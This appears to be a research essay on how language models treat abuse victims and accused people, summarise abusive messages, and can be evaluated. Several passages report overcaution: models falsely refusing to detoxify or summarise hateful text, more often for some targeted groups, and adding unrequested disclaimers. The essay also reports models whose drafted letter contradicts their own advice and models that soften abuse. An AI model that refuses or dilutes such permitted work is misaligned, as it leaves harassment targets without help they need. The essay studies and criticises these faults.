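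In many answers, the letter contradicted the advice. Of the letters the five models wrote, 83% came with at least some recognition of her position, and 67% with a description of his behavior as control or something similar. Gemini 3.5 Flash told her that his argument was manipulation and then drafted a letter in which she agreed to the tracking. An evaluator who read only the advice would approve of the answer, even though the letter is the part her boyfriend will see.

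Lyu and colleagues count declining to write the letter as part of a protective answer. That is debatable, because a woman who is afraid of what her boyfriend will do tonight may have good reasons to placate him. But she can't make that choice well if the model's answer is that she was in the wrong. The five models' answers were also less protective in Chinese, where 20% avoided giving in to him, compared with 70% in English.

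The answer about the photos ends with safety advice for next time, which implies that she should have taken those precautions already. Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, found a real example among 250 answers to questions from people facing stalking and other abuse through technology. HopeChat, a chatbot for survivors of domestic violence, told a user that an ex-partner might find a new account, "especially if you haven't taken steps to protect your privacy". The information may be correct, but "These settings make the account harder to find" would have conveyed it without suggesting that the user had been careless.

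The order of an answer can do similar damage. When a user asked about hidden cameras or trackers, Claude Opus 4.1 first suggested that feeling watched may reflect a mental health condition, and then addressed the safety concern. A good adviser might raise that possibility, but someone who reads it first will probably think the chatbot doesn't believe her.

A better answer to the woman with the photos would be:

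> No, it wasn't your fault. Sending photos to your boyfriend gave nobody permission to share them. Posting someone's intimate photos without consent is serious, and in many countries it is a crime. You say the photos came from Ruben's account, and he says a friend had his phone. I can't tell from your message which of them posted the photos. If you might want to report this, it would help to record the name of the group, the sender and the time before anyone deletes the post.

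The answer can be definite that she wasn't at fault, because either Ruben or his friend posted the photos and Ruben doesn't claim that she agreed. Only Ruben's guilt is uncertain, so the answer leaves that open. The advice concerns something she can still do, and it mentions evidence early because Tabassum and colleagues found that chatbots sometimes recommend steps that destroy it.

### How experts rated advice to survivors

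Judging whether an answer is good takes expertise that researchers have only recently worked out how to organize. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori et al., 2026), researchers at New York University and the University of Wisconsin–Madison rated 268 answers to questions such as how to tell whether an ex-partner has installed spyware. Two of the researchers had training in supporting survivors and worked with them directly.

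For each answer, two raters first agreed on which sources to trust, about three on average, such as a survivors' organization or the manufacturer's documentation. They then rated accuracy and completeness on three-point scales and marked the answer as safe or unsafe. Unsafe answers included those that didn't warn the survivor that a change to a device might alert the abuser. The raters also wrote down their reasons, including what the answer got wrong or left out. They judged 86% of the answers imperfect in accuracy, completeness or safety. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, are now old, so the method is more interesting than the percentage.

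The researchers thought that only people who had experienced such abuse could judge whether a survivor could act on the advice, so they asked 114 survivors instead of rating this themselves. Some found the answers overwhelmingly long. Questions of blame could be handled the same way. A lawyer can say whether an answer describes an offence correctly, but a survivor is better placed to say whether it made her feel accused.

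Two raters independently coded 30 answers to check that they applied the scales in the same way. They had good agreement on completeness (Cohen's kappa 0.75) and safety (0.73). Both rated all 30 answers as completely accurate, so the check couldn't show whether two experts would notice the same mistakes. They later found inaccuracies in at least 44% of each model's answers. Each researcher reviewed the other's ratings afterwards, which makes an overlooked error less likely.

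None of the experts' criteria covers blame, so an answer could be accurate, complete and safe and still tell the survivor that she should have chosen a better password. Tabassum and colleagues added a rating for bias, which included victim-blaming, and gave the task to three coders, two with backgrounds in social work. Explicit bias was uncommon. The coders' agreement was almost perfect by Gwet's AC1 (0.96), which works well for rare labels, but poor by Krippendorff's alpha (0.30), which corrects more heavily for chance. They agreed that most answers contained no bias but often disagreed about which answers did. The judges in the Swiss court study had the same difficulty with softening, so a single rater, human or model, is not enough to decide whether an answer blames the victim.

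### Guilt from one side's account

The blaming answer about the photos also makes the opposite mistake by stating that "Ruben was wrong to share the photos", although he denies sharing them and the chatbot has heard only from her. If she forwards that answer to the cycling club, the members may treat it as an impartial verdict.

Models tend to affirm a user's account of a conflict, as Lyu and colleagues note from earlier research. If Ruben described the same week to the same chatbot, it might well express sympathy for a man whose friend had played a cruel trick on him. An investigator who received both conversations would learn nothing about who posted the photos.

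Small differences in how someone tells a story can also change a chatbot's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on variants of 2,939 everyday conflicts. In one variant, the researchers replaced the narrator's closing question about being in the wrong with "I don't think I did anything wrong here." They expected this to help the narrator, but three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A chatbot shouldn't judge a complainant more harshly for being sure of herself, or an accused person for firmly denying the allegation.

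A chatbot's verdict can also depend on gender. Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, took 11,270 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a personal conflict. They rewrote each post in four versions, so that the narrator and the other person could each be a man or a woman, and asked four models for a verdict. The odds that a model blamed the narrator were 2.7 to 9.2 times as high, depending on the model, when the other person was a woman rather than a man, and 9% to 52% lower when the narrator was a woman.

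In one post, the narrator refused to move near a partner's university because the degree didn't seem worth the rent and the debt. All four models judged a male narrator not at fault when the partner was his boyfriend, but three judged him at fault when the partner was his girlfriend.

Even these large increases in the odds left most verdicts unchanged. If a model has a 2% chance of blaming the narrator of a particular post, multiplying the odds by 9.2 raises the chance to about 16%, so the model will still usually clear him. Changing one person's gender altered between 5% and 19% of verdicts, and some of those changes went against women. The posts were also about ordinary quarrels, and nobody knows whether the pattern is as strong in accounts of abuse. But these models were harshest on narrators in the position of a man who asks a chatbot to assess a woman's complaint against him.

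*Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 4 detected partner violence in about 40% of cases when both partners were women, but in 31% when the victim was a man and his partner a woman. It recognized an intention to control the victim in 40% of the first group and 22% of the second. A model biased in favor of women can therefore be unfair to men accused of abuse and also dismissive of men who are victims of it.

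Even when the verdict is the same, a model's explanation can treat people unequally. *Harsher on Male?* (2026) measures this by counting words that condemn the person who broke the rules, such as "toxic" or "manipulative", and words that excuse the behavior, such as "insecure" or "needs reassurance". Both kinds of word describe character or motives, which a model can't learn from one message. A model that assesses a complaint should avoid both and describe what the person is said to have done.

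### Wording that leaves the finding open

An investigator has to reach her own conclusion and give reasons for it, so she needs facts she can check and has little use for a chatbot's opinion that a man is guilty. *An AI-Based Approach to Early Reporting and Justice Initiation* (2026) describes a chatbot that helps survivors of image-based abuse draft a report. The paper cites expert advice that such reports need specific and unique details and that survivors should record those details early.

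An analysis can sound cautious and still favor one interpretation. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) examined 72 answers from Claude, GPT and Gemini about ambiguous social situations. In 63 of them, the model used words such as "maybe" or "it seems" but built the answer around a single interpretation. "It seems that he may have harassed her, so you should consider a formal warning" contains two hedges but still assumes that he harassed her.

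A more reliable approach is to report each account, say what it would amount to if it were accurate, and identify what could settle the difference. Suppose that the personnel department appoints an investigator to examine the pharmacist's complaint from Quay Street, and that she gives a model the complaint and the company's policy, which defines sexual harassment to include unwanted touching. The model could write:

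> The pharmacist says Mr Dellow put his hand on her waist and kept hold of her after she told him to let go, which would be sexual harassment as the policy defines it. Mr Dellow says he touched her arm to get past her, which would be incidental contact that the definition probably does not cover. The complaint does not settle which account is right, but Ana Prieto may be able to say where his hand was and what the pharmacist told him. Mr Dellow says he cut the shifts because of the budget, and the company's records should show whether that decision came before 12 March. His reported answer does not mention the text message, which the pharmacist may still have on her phone.

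This proposed wording gives the investigator a witness to interview, a date to check and a gap in the manager's answer, without committing her to anything. It neither implies that Dellow is guilty nor casts doubt on the pharmacist.

An overcautious model is most likely to omit the middle step, which is to state what the conduct would amount to. Without it, the investigator can't tell from the analysis whether she is looking at a misunderstanding or at grounds for dismissal. The step matters even more to a victim who is asking for herself. According to research that Lyu and colleagues cite, people usually look for help only after they have recognized a situation as abuse, so a model that never uses the word may delay that recognition. The model should specify which definition it is applying, because a workplace policy may forbid conduct that the criminal law does not, and criminal law differs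 between countries.

A condition such as "if true" can sound skeptical when a chatbot applies it only to the woman's account, much as "alleged victim" does. Applying the same condition to both accounts avoids this. It doesn't create the false balance of "you were both hurt", because it treats both accounts as untested without dividing the blame between the two people for what one of them describes.

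The model can state some facts without an "if". If the investigator has seen the text message on the pharmacist's phone, the model can state what it says and express uncertainty only about who wrote it, if Dellow denies writing it. If a tribunal has already ruled, the model should report the ruling plainly. Keeping the "if" after the tribunal has accepted her account would cast doubt on something the tribunal has decided.

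## Summaries of abusive messages for targets and moderators

The pharmacist received one insulting text, but a journalist or politician may receive hundreds of abusive messages in a day and may want to know whether any of them threatens her without reading the rest. Content moderators, who decide which posts a platform removes, read such messages for a living. A summarizer used by either group works from the abusive messages themselves.

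### Harassment Manager and Perspective

In March 2022, Google's Jigsaw unit released the code of Harassment Manager, a web app for women in public life. The app let them hide toxic replies on Twitter (now X), block the senders and document the harassment, as Jigsaw's Patricia Georgiou described in an interview with Flores (2022), *Google Jigsaw Introduces New Tool to Protect High-Risk Online Users*. Think with Google's *Toxicity online* explains the need for the app with a survey in which 63% of women journalists said they had been threatened or harassed online. About 40% of those had avoided certain stories as a result.

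The Thomson Reuters Foundation offered journalists a similar tool, TRFilter. According to Adweek's *Thomson Reuters Foundation, Google’s Jigsaw, Twitter Take Steps to Protect Journalists*, users could block, mute or save flagged comments in bulk without reading them, and download reports for an employer or the police.

Harassment Manager used Perspective, another Jigsaw product, to find likely abuse, according to Engadget's *Google's Jigsaw open sources its anti-harassment tool to help protect journalists*. Perspective gives a short text a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. It separately scores insults, threats and a few other categories.

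Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the scores. One problem they describe is that Jigsaw adjusted the scores to an even mix of toxic and harmless texts, which few inboxes resemble. Suppose that a score *s* were the exact probability of toxicity in such a mix. In an inbox where a share *p* of the messages is toxic, the odds that a message with this score is toxic would be:

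s / (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

When one message in 20 is toxic, the odds that a message scoring 0.7, a common cut-off, is toxic are 7/3 × 1/19, or a probability of about 11%. During an attack in which 80% of messages are toxic, the probability at the same score is about 90%. A user who sets the cut-off on a quiet day will therefore get quite different results during an attack.

Perspective also does not account for who is writing, to whom, or what they wrote before. It processes only the first 501 characters, so it would miss a threat at the end of a long message. It scored one abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97.

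Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026 because there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw isn't offering help with moving to another service. Any copy of Harassment Manager that still depends on Perspective will stop sorting messages unless somebody connects a different classifier.

### What is replacing the scores

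In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a discussion among users of the forum software Discourse, one participant reports that customers have switched to a language model feature that sorts posts according to instructions each community can write. Writing their own instructions would also help targets of harassment, who could ask for any message that mentions their home, family or routine, even if it is polite.

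Hartmann and colleagues find faults in all the ready-made alternatives they examined. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's free moderation service has 13 fixed categories, and its underlying model may change without the user noticing. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, two open models, accept a written policy, but their results then depend on whoever wrote it.

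Hartmann and colleagues want any successor to consider the sender, the target and the earlier conversation. They concede that this means collecting more personal data about people already at risk. For a harassment target, collecting it is probably justified if the data stays on her own device, because many threats make sense only to someone who knows her circumstances.

### Five messages to a sports reporter

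The following messages to a radio sports reporter are invented, with the insults masked.

| Received | Account | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday 3 May, 21:04 | northbank77 | "Stick to the weather, you [insult]." |
| Sunday 3 May, 21:10 | kestrel_fan | "Who let this [sexist slur] near a microphone?" |
| Sunday 3 May, 22:31 | northbank77 | "[Sexual insult.] Go home." |
| Monday 4 May, 07:15 | m_tarn | "Nice blue bike. You lock it behind the library at six every Tuesday. See you there." |
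| Monday 4 May, 08:02 | oldgoat5 | "I'll kick you into the sun, you [insult]." |

A model that sorts the messages by type might tell her:

> You received five messages: three insults, one threat and one other message.

This spares her the insults but could get her hurt. If she opens the one threat, she will find the message about the sun and stop worrying. The message about the bicycle is under "other" because it contains no rude words, and a classifier based only on wording would probably give it a low score. A report of only the flagged messages would also omit it.

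The bicycle message is alarming because a stranger knows where she will be and when. It could still be innocent, perhaps from a colleague with an unfamiliar account name. She can check that in a few seconds, so the model should show her the message even when the model is unsure.

A better answer has layers. It starts with an overview that puts possible threats first, and it leaves the original text one click away:

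> You received five messages from four accounts on 3 and 4 May. One may be a threat to your safety. The account m_tarn describes where you lock your bicycle at six on Tuesdays and says "See you there". Tomorrow, 5 May, is a Tuesday. If you don't know this person, you may want to change your plans and contact the police today. Another message threatens something physically impossible. The other three are insults, one of them sexual, and two come from the same account. You can open any message in full or export a record with the exact words.

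The overview accounts for all five messages, so she can tell that the model hasn't skipped one. It describes the insults in general terms but the threat specifically, because a softened version such as "one message mentions your bicycle" would be nearly as dangerous as the count.

The police need the exact words, unmasked, with the date and time of each message, the account name and a link. Ordinary software should copy these from the stored messages. A model that retypes them may correct the spelling or tone down a word, as GPT-4o-mini did when it paraphrased obscene sentences, which makes the record unreliable as evidence. The record should also include the three insults, since they may show that one account keeps coming back.

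PEN America, an organization that defends writers' freedom of expression, advises people in its *Online Harassment Field Manual* to save screenshots and links before they report a message, because the platform may then remove it. A tool that mutes or deletes abuse in bulk should therefore save everything first. PEN America also suggests asking a trusted friend to help with the documentation, and a friend who knows the reporter's routine might spot the bicycle message faster than a model would.

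### Whether softer text protects moderators

Research on protecting moderators began with images. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers*, Karunakaran and Ramakrishan (2019) changed the images in a live review queue. Greyscale reduced the images' emotional impact, but reviewers found fully blurred images hard to work with.

In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) asked online workers to sort images as sexual, graphic or safe, and compared unblurred images with five blurred designs. A strong blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by 27 percentage points. Workers who could reveal a small area by moving the mouse over it were as fast and accurate as those who saw unblurred images. In this group, 18% said the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images.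 However, the balance of positive and negative feelings did not differ significantly between the designs, and each worker saw only nine images.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried the same idea with text in *HateBuffer*. They had 80 people, 11 with moderation experience, decide whether to delete each of 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. GPT-4o wrote milder versions of the offensive expressions, and the researchers picked the ones that best kept the meaning. Each of four groups saw a different version of the comments. The mood score runs from −24 to +24.

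| What the group saw | Severity rating of hateful comments (1–5) | Mood before and after | Minutes needed | Hateful comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 12.0 → 2.0 | 18.1 | 62% |
| Target of the hate hidden | 3.56 | 10.7 → 2.7 | 18.1 | 54% |
| Offensive words softened | 3.66 | 10.4 → 0.2 | 26.1 | 67% |
| Both changes, originals on click | 3.58 | 10.4 → −0.3 | 25.2 | 71% |

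The changes made the comments seem less hateful, and 75% of the people who read softened words thought the softening had protected them. But their mood fell about as far as everyone else's, and they were just as tired. The differences in deletion rates could be due to chance.

Park, Kim and colleagues suggest that the softened text took longer to read because people tried to work out the original wording. Participants who couldn't see the originals also kept some comments they later wanted to delete, because the softening had hidden a slur. A moderator whose decision depends on one word needs to be able to see that word.

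In *Awe Versus Aww*, Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022) had more than 300 experienced moderators judge 200 invented posts, with pictures of baby animals or landscapes during breaks. The pictures helped little, and the longer people had worked as moderators, the worse they felt. The experiment lasted less than an hour, while moderators do this work for years.

HateBuffer changed the words, but people still had to read all 100 comments. An overview that lets the reader skip most of them might help more, and there is a little evidence that overviews help targets of harassment. Park, Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study of ReSPect, a tool that summarizes hostile replies to a person's posts. Its users said the replies affected them less when they knew what was coming, even if they went on to read them. This seems to contradict the finding that trigger warnings don't soften the experience. One explanation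 may be that a summary describes what is coming, while a warning only indicates that it will be bad. But the ReSPect result relies on users' reports of their own feelings, and HateBuffer's users also felt protected even though their mood scores showed no benefit.

The safer way to reduce moderators' work is to give them fewer messages to read. If 400 accounts post the same insult, a model can group the copies so that a moderator judges the wording once. Posts that address a different person, or that add a place or a time, should stay outside the group.

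### When to repeat the exact words

The sports reporter has a right to see every word people sent her, but a summary that quotes the insults when she hasn't asked for them exposes her to them again. The summary should describe the insults and let her decide whether to read them.

An investigator needs the exact quotations, but when the file passes to a manager, a lawyer and an IT department, it may expose people to abusive language they don't need to read. If the main report describes the messages and an attachment quotes them, people who need the exact words can find them and others can avoid them.

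The public has a weaker claim than targets or moderators to see the exact words of an abusive message. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips drew on interviews with journalists to show how coverage of extremists and online harassers, even when critical, gave them an audience they couldn't have reached themselves. Phillips advises reporters to ask whether a story has already spread beyond the community where it began, because if it hasn't, their reporting may spread it.

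Later research makes it plausible that quoted abuse spreads widely. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of Facebook and Twitter in which hostility toward an opposing group was the strongest predictor of how often people shared a post. Another study found that toxic Twitter conversations attracted more replies and longer reply chains. Both studies looked at original posts, so they don't show how many people share a news report that quotes one. An article that condemns the abuse might spread less, or readers might share it to express outrage and spread the quoted abuse as well.

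Repeated attacks may also persuade readers. One HateBuffer participant, who read the unmodified comments, didn't believe that some baseball players had done anything wrong, but began to wonder after reading enough attacks on them. This is one person's remark in an interview, but harassers presumably hope for that effect.

A public summary of the five messages could read:

> A sports reporter received five abusive or threatening messages in two days. One sender described part of her daily routine and said they would see her there.

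The summary omits the account names, which would bring the senders attention, and the insults, which add nothing to the word "abusive". Most importantly, it omits the library where she leaves her bicycle. The police need that location, but publishing it would show other harassers where to find her.

Sometimes the public needs to know the wording of an abusive message. For instance, when a court decides whether a sentence was a threat, readers can't judge the decision without seeing the sentence. The summary can quote it once, in the body and not the headline, and mask any slur that is irrelevant to the legal question.

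Researchers face the same choice when they publish collections of abuse. Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts, with an identifier in place of each text, so that others can study the tool after it closes. They acknowledge that people can still use the identifiers to find the originals.

### Refusals that depend on who is under attack

A tool that softens or describes abusive messages works only if its model will process them. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM in the Loop* that GPT-4o-mini removed toxic wording about as well as human annotators. But as with court rulings, the text itself can trigger a refusal, even though a rule like OpenAI's would permit the task.

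Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models tens of thousands of hateful or offensive English texts from three collections and asked them to remove the toxicity while keeping the meaning. Between 2.7% and 32.5% of the answers counted as refusals, depending on the model and the collection. The count includes answers that did the task but added unwanted moral advice, so some of these users would still have received a usable text.

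The refusals were uneven. For each kind of target, such as religion or nationality, the researchers calculated a ratio:

R = share of the refused texts / share of all texts

If 10% of all texts attack people's religion but 15% of the refused texts do, R is 1.5. An R of 1 means the models refuse texts about that kind of target as often as they refuse texts overall.

| What the text refers to | Average R |
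|---|---|
| Nationality | 1.63 |
| Religion | 1.49 |
| Political ideology | 1.36 |
| Ability | 0.99 |
| Body type | 0.96 |
| Gender and sex | 0.81 |

If a model refused 10% of texts overall, these ratios would mean that it refused about 16% of those that refer to nationality and 8% of those that refer to gender. It would then refuse to help a woman attacked for her nationality about twice as often as one attacked for being a woman.

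The ratios don't show that the targeted group alone causes the refusals. Models also refused the more toxic texts more often, and the researchers didn't adjust the ratios for toxicity, so attacks on nationality may have been harsher. Swear words mattered less, since only about 20% of the refused texts in the collection with the most refusals contained any.

A language model, Phi-4, labelled both the refusals and the groups. On a sample of 200 answers, its refusal labels agreed reasonably well with those of two people (kappa 0.67 and 0.70), though the two people agreed better with each other (0.88). The nine models are mostly small and no longer current, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's products.

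Refusal rates also varied by language. Gemma 2 refused more than 40% of the Spanish texts, while GPT-4o-mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. Im and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini probably refused so few because it failed to detect the abuse. A model that misses abuse in Chinese may also fail to flag a threat.

Models are also inconsistent when users ask for new harmful content about a group. Khorramrouz and Levy, in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, found that whether a model refuses depends partly on the group's gender, sexual orientation, nationality or religion. Refusing these requests protects the group, but refusing to help the sports reporter with messages she has already received leaves her to read them herself.

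If a model refuses to summarize a message, a tool for harassment targets should therefore treat that message as unread. The tool can try another model, and if that fails too, it should list the message as "not summarized" with the sender and time, so that the target or a friend can open it. If the tool dropped the message about the bicycle without saying so, the reporter wouldn't know about it and would go to the library on Tuesday as usual.

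## How to test a summary of abuse or harassment

The first overview of the sports reporter's messages contained no false statements, and the model did not refuse to write it. A test that checks only for refusals and invented facts would pass it, even though it hides the message about her bicycle.

Researchers have good methods for measuring what a summary omits or invents, but no standard way to measure whether it exposes a victim, hides who acted or repeats an insult for no reason. The measures suggested here for those faults still need to be tested on real complaints.

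### The reader comes first

Before scoring a summary, a tester should write down who will read it and what they will use it for. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist of 45 questions for people who use language models as judges, and the checklist covers the intended audience early on. The paper also notes that studies of automatic summarization rarely make clear what kind of summary they evaluate or what it is for. For the pharmacist's complaint, the tester need only write that three senior managers will decide whether to open an investigation and do not yet need to know who the people are.

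A general quality score can't replace this step. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, asked 20 volunteers, including researchers and nurses, to put questions from their own work to a system that searched for relevant studies. Each volunteer then compared four summaries of what it found. Across 420 comparisons, no automatic measure matched the readers' choices much better than chance. Even judge models given the reader's role and needs did no better. The two judge models were fairly weak and the summaries were about science, so a newer model might do better on complaints. Until that is tested, a high general score is poor evidence that a summary suits its reader.

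### Listing the critical facts

The next step is to list the facts in the source text and mark the critical ones, meaning those whose loss could change the reader's decision. In an account of abuse, these usually include the act, who did it, whether the other person consented, any threats, and whether the account is an allegation or a finding. For the three managers, the complaint contains 11 critical facts:

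1. The man is her manager.
2. He put his hand on her waist.
3. He asked her to come home with him.
4. She said no and told him to take his hand away.
5. He kept hold of her.
6. A witness told him to stop.
7. He sent her an insulting text.
8. He cut her shifts.
9. These are allegations, and he disputes them.
10. He says he touched her arm to get past her.
11. He says the shifts changed because of the budget.

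Her age and the wording of the text message belong on the full list, but these readers can decide without them. The complaint contains no threat, but the possible threat would be the first entry for the sports reporter's inbox.

A model can help write such lists. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, built a test called OmniCSEval from 1,800 conversations, including medical consultations and meetings. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed the key facts in each conversation and then reviewed its own proposals. The facts it kept went straight onto the list. Four researchers checked only the facts it had rejected, and restored a fact if both members of a pair agreed it was key.

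This saves a lot of work, but the list can't include a fact that the model never proposed. A model that leaves a woman's "no" out of a summary may also leave it out of the key facts, and the test would then miss the omission. For accounts of abuse, a person should read the source and write the entries on consent, threats and who acted. Before seeing any summaries, two people should mark the critical facts separately and settle their differences, because even the researchers' agreement on the rejected facts was only fairly good (Cohen's kappa 0.60).

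### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Critical-fact recall | Critical facts kept ÷ critical facts in the source | Established method, applied to critical facts |
| Precision | Supported statements ÷ all statements | Established |
| Named actors | Acts with the actor named ÷ acts kept whose actor the source names | Proposal |
| Exposure | Number of identifying details the reader doesn't need | Proposal |
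| Repeated abuse | Number of abusive expressions the reader doesn't need | Proposal |
| Additions | Number of warnings, comments or notices nobody asked for | Extension of existing disclaimer counts |

Recall of key facts has been in use for some time. *FineSurE* (2024) matched summaries against a list of key facts, which shows a tester exactly which facts are missing. Zhou and colleagues call the result completeness. For a source with *N* key facts, the formula is:

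completeness = (*k*<sub>1</sub> + *k*<sub>2</sub> + … + *k<sub>N</sub>*) / *N*

Here *k<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if at least one sentence in the summary supports fact *i*, and 0 otherwise. To measure precision, which they call faithfulness, a model breaks the summary into single statements and a judge checks each one against the source.

A summarizer can have high precision and still omit most of the key facts. When GPT-4o summarized meetings for OmniCSEval, the transcripts supported 97.6% of its statements, but the summaries kept only 36.5% of the key facts. Short summaries were a reasonable response, since the instruction was just to summarize the conversation and didn't specify a reader or length.

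For the named-actor measure, a role such as "her manager" counts as a name, because the reader needs to know who acted but not necessarily the person's name. Only acts that appear in the summary count, since recall already covers the missing ones. Warnings and helpline notices count as additions and don't affect precision.

Testers should report refusals separately from summary scores, because a refused request produces no summary to score. Counting a refusal as zero would make a model that refuses look like one that writes terrible summaries, while ignoring refusals would inflate the average score of a model that refuses the hardest documents. A tester can report that a model refused 7 of 100 requests, give scores for the other 93, and compare two models only on documents that both summarized.

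### Scores for the pharmacist's complaint

These are the scores for the six outputs that the caseworker might receive.

| Output | Refused? | Recall | Precision | Named actors | Exposure | Repeated abuse | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| With disclaimer | No | 9/11 | 100% | 4/4 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Softened | No | 2/11 | 100% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager left out | No | 7/11 | 100% | 0/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
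| Too much detail | No | 9/11 | 100% | 4/4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Good summary | No | 11/11 | 100% | 5/5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the six outputs are bad. Counting refusals catches one of them, and counting disclaimers catches another. Checking precision catches none, because nothing in the five summaries contradicts the complaint. A precision check would catch a sentence such as "A witness saw him put his hand on her waist", because Ana Prieto walked in later.

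The softened version has perfect precision because vague statements are easy to support. For example, a text that is insulting is also unfriendly. Its recall is low because it keeps only two critical facts, that the man is her manager and that he disputes what she reports. None of the acts are recognizable, so named actors cannot be calculated.

The overly detailed version includes six facts these readers don't need: the branch, her position as its only night pharmacist, her age, her husband's treatment, and the names of the manager and the witness. It leaves out that Martin Dellow is her manager, which matters far more to the decision than her age.

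This version and the version with the disclaimer both average 94% across recall, precision and named actors. The caseworker can fix the disclaimer by deleting two sentences. But if she sends this version, colleagues may find out who complained, and nobody can undo that. Including exposure in the average wouldn't solve the problem in a large test, because if 99 summaries score 100% and one that identifies a complainant scores zero, the model still averages 99%.

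Testers should therefore report serious faults as counts and decide in advance which ones make a summary fail. One possible rule is that a summary fails, whatever its other scores, if it identifies a complainant to people who don't need to know who she is or leaves out that she refused. Chehbouni and colleagues similarly ask whether evaluators present results without averaging them together, and what harm a wrong result could cause.

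Some of the scores are debatable. In the version that leaves out the manager, the first three sentences state the employee's allegations as facts, and only the last calls them allegations. Those three sentences are marked as supported in the table, but a stricter tester could require "she says" for each claim and mark them as unsupported. Even the good summary says that her shifts fell from five to two, which could identify her to anyone with access to the rota. That detail shows how much work she lost, so it is probably worth keeping for senior managers, but not for a wider audience. A team should settle such questions before scoring and apply the same answers to every model.

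### What an automatic judge can grade

Once people have written the list of facts, an LLM judge can do much of the counting. Zhou and colleagues compared seven judge models with human raters on 120 summaries. The best, DeepSeek-V3.2, was very good at recognizing whether a summary contained a key fact, with a score of 0.958 out of 1 (the macro F1, which gives equal weight to facts that are present and facts that are missing). It was less reliable at checking whether the source supported a statement. For that task, the researchers used:

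balanced accuracy = (supported statements accepted + unsupported statements caught) / 2

Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported statements a judge accepts and the share of unsupported statements it rejects. Ordinary accuracy would be misleading because models' summaries contain few unsupported statements. If 4% are unsupported, a judge that accepts every statement has 96% ordinary accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, because it catches none of the unsupported ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 87.1% balanced accuracy, and GPT-4o, the previous best judge, reached 77.4%.

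Suppose that the judge is right about 87% of both supported and unsupported statements, and that 40 of 1,000 statements are unsupported. It will catch about 35 of the 40 but also flag about 125 supported statements, so nearly four out of five flags will be false alarms. A person should therefore check the flagged statements before anyone reports a precision score.

These results come from ordinary conversations, and a judge may grade a summary of a harassment complaint less reliably, or refuse to grade it. Testers can check by adding faults to a summary and seeing whether its score falls. Cachola and colleagues tested general measures this way. When they added as many as five sentences from unrelated documents to a summary, one judge rated the summaries as more informative. When they rewrote summaries for the wrong audience, several scores rose.

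For the complaint, a tester could make several copies of the good summary and put one fault in each. One copy omits her "no", another reads "a hand was placed on her waist", and a third adds "at Quay Street". If a judge often misses one of these faults, people should check summaries for that fault themselves.

Judges can probably count refusals without much supervision, but Wuhrmann and colleagues found that judges may not score softening consistently. For the named-actor measure, a judge can find a missing actor, but a person should check a sample.

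Checking whether a summary exposes someone's identity takes more human work. Software can search for names and addresses, but the text doesn't always show which details identify someone. "The van driver" identifies a person if the company has only one driver but not if it has 50, so someone who knows the workplace has to judge such details.

People also need to judge whether a summary blames the victim or makes the act sound milder, and they should rate these faults separately. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) argues against relying on overall preference and has people rate separate qualities. A reader who only picks the better of two summaries of an assault may choose the one that reads more smoothly, and it may do so because it leaves out the attacker's use of force.

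### Testing a model against its maker's rules

Testers can also judge a summary against the developer's published rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For each rule, a model invented situations where the rule would apply and wrote requests to test it. Other models then judged whether the answers complied. The three companies' leading models followed their own maker's rules in 64% to 84% of answers. Those figures don't measure compliance in everyday use, because the researchers chose requests that would produce both good and bad answers. The models are also now old.

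The method suits OpenAI's rule on transforming user-supplied text, and the researchers' list of rule topics includes transforming sensitive content. A team could test the model on rulings and complaints it should summarize, and on requests it should refuse, such as one from a harasser who asks for a translation and says how he will use it. The team should use the rule's current wording, because OpenAI has revised its Model Spec since that study.

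The team should also write more than 20 requests per rule, the number Ahmed and colleagues used. A model that breaks a rule in one answer out of ten still has a 12% chance of passing all 20 requests (0.9<sup>20</sup>).

Judges can also take a rule too literally. In one test, a user asked how to resuscitate a friend who was unconscious beside a swimming pool. The rule required models to try to prevent imminent harm, but allowed only generic advice with a disclaimer. All the judges marked the models down for explaining what to do. A literal judge could make the opposite mistake with a summary, approving one that describes abuse as "an uncomfortable interaction" because OpenAI's transformation rule allows it. Even a model that follows the rule perfectly therefore needs a recall test.

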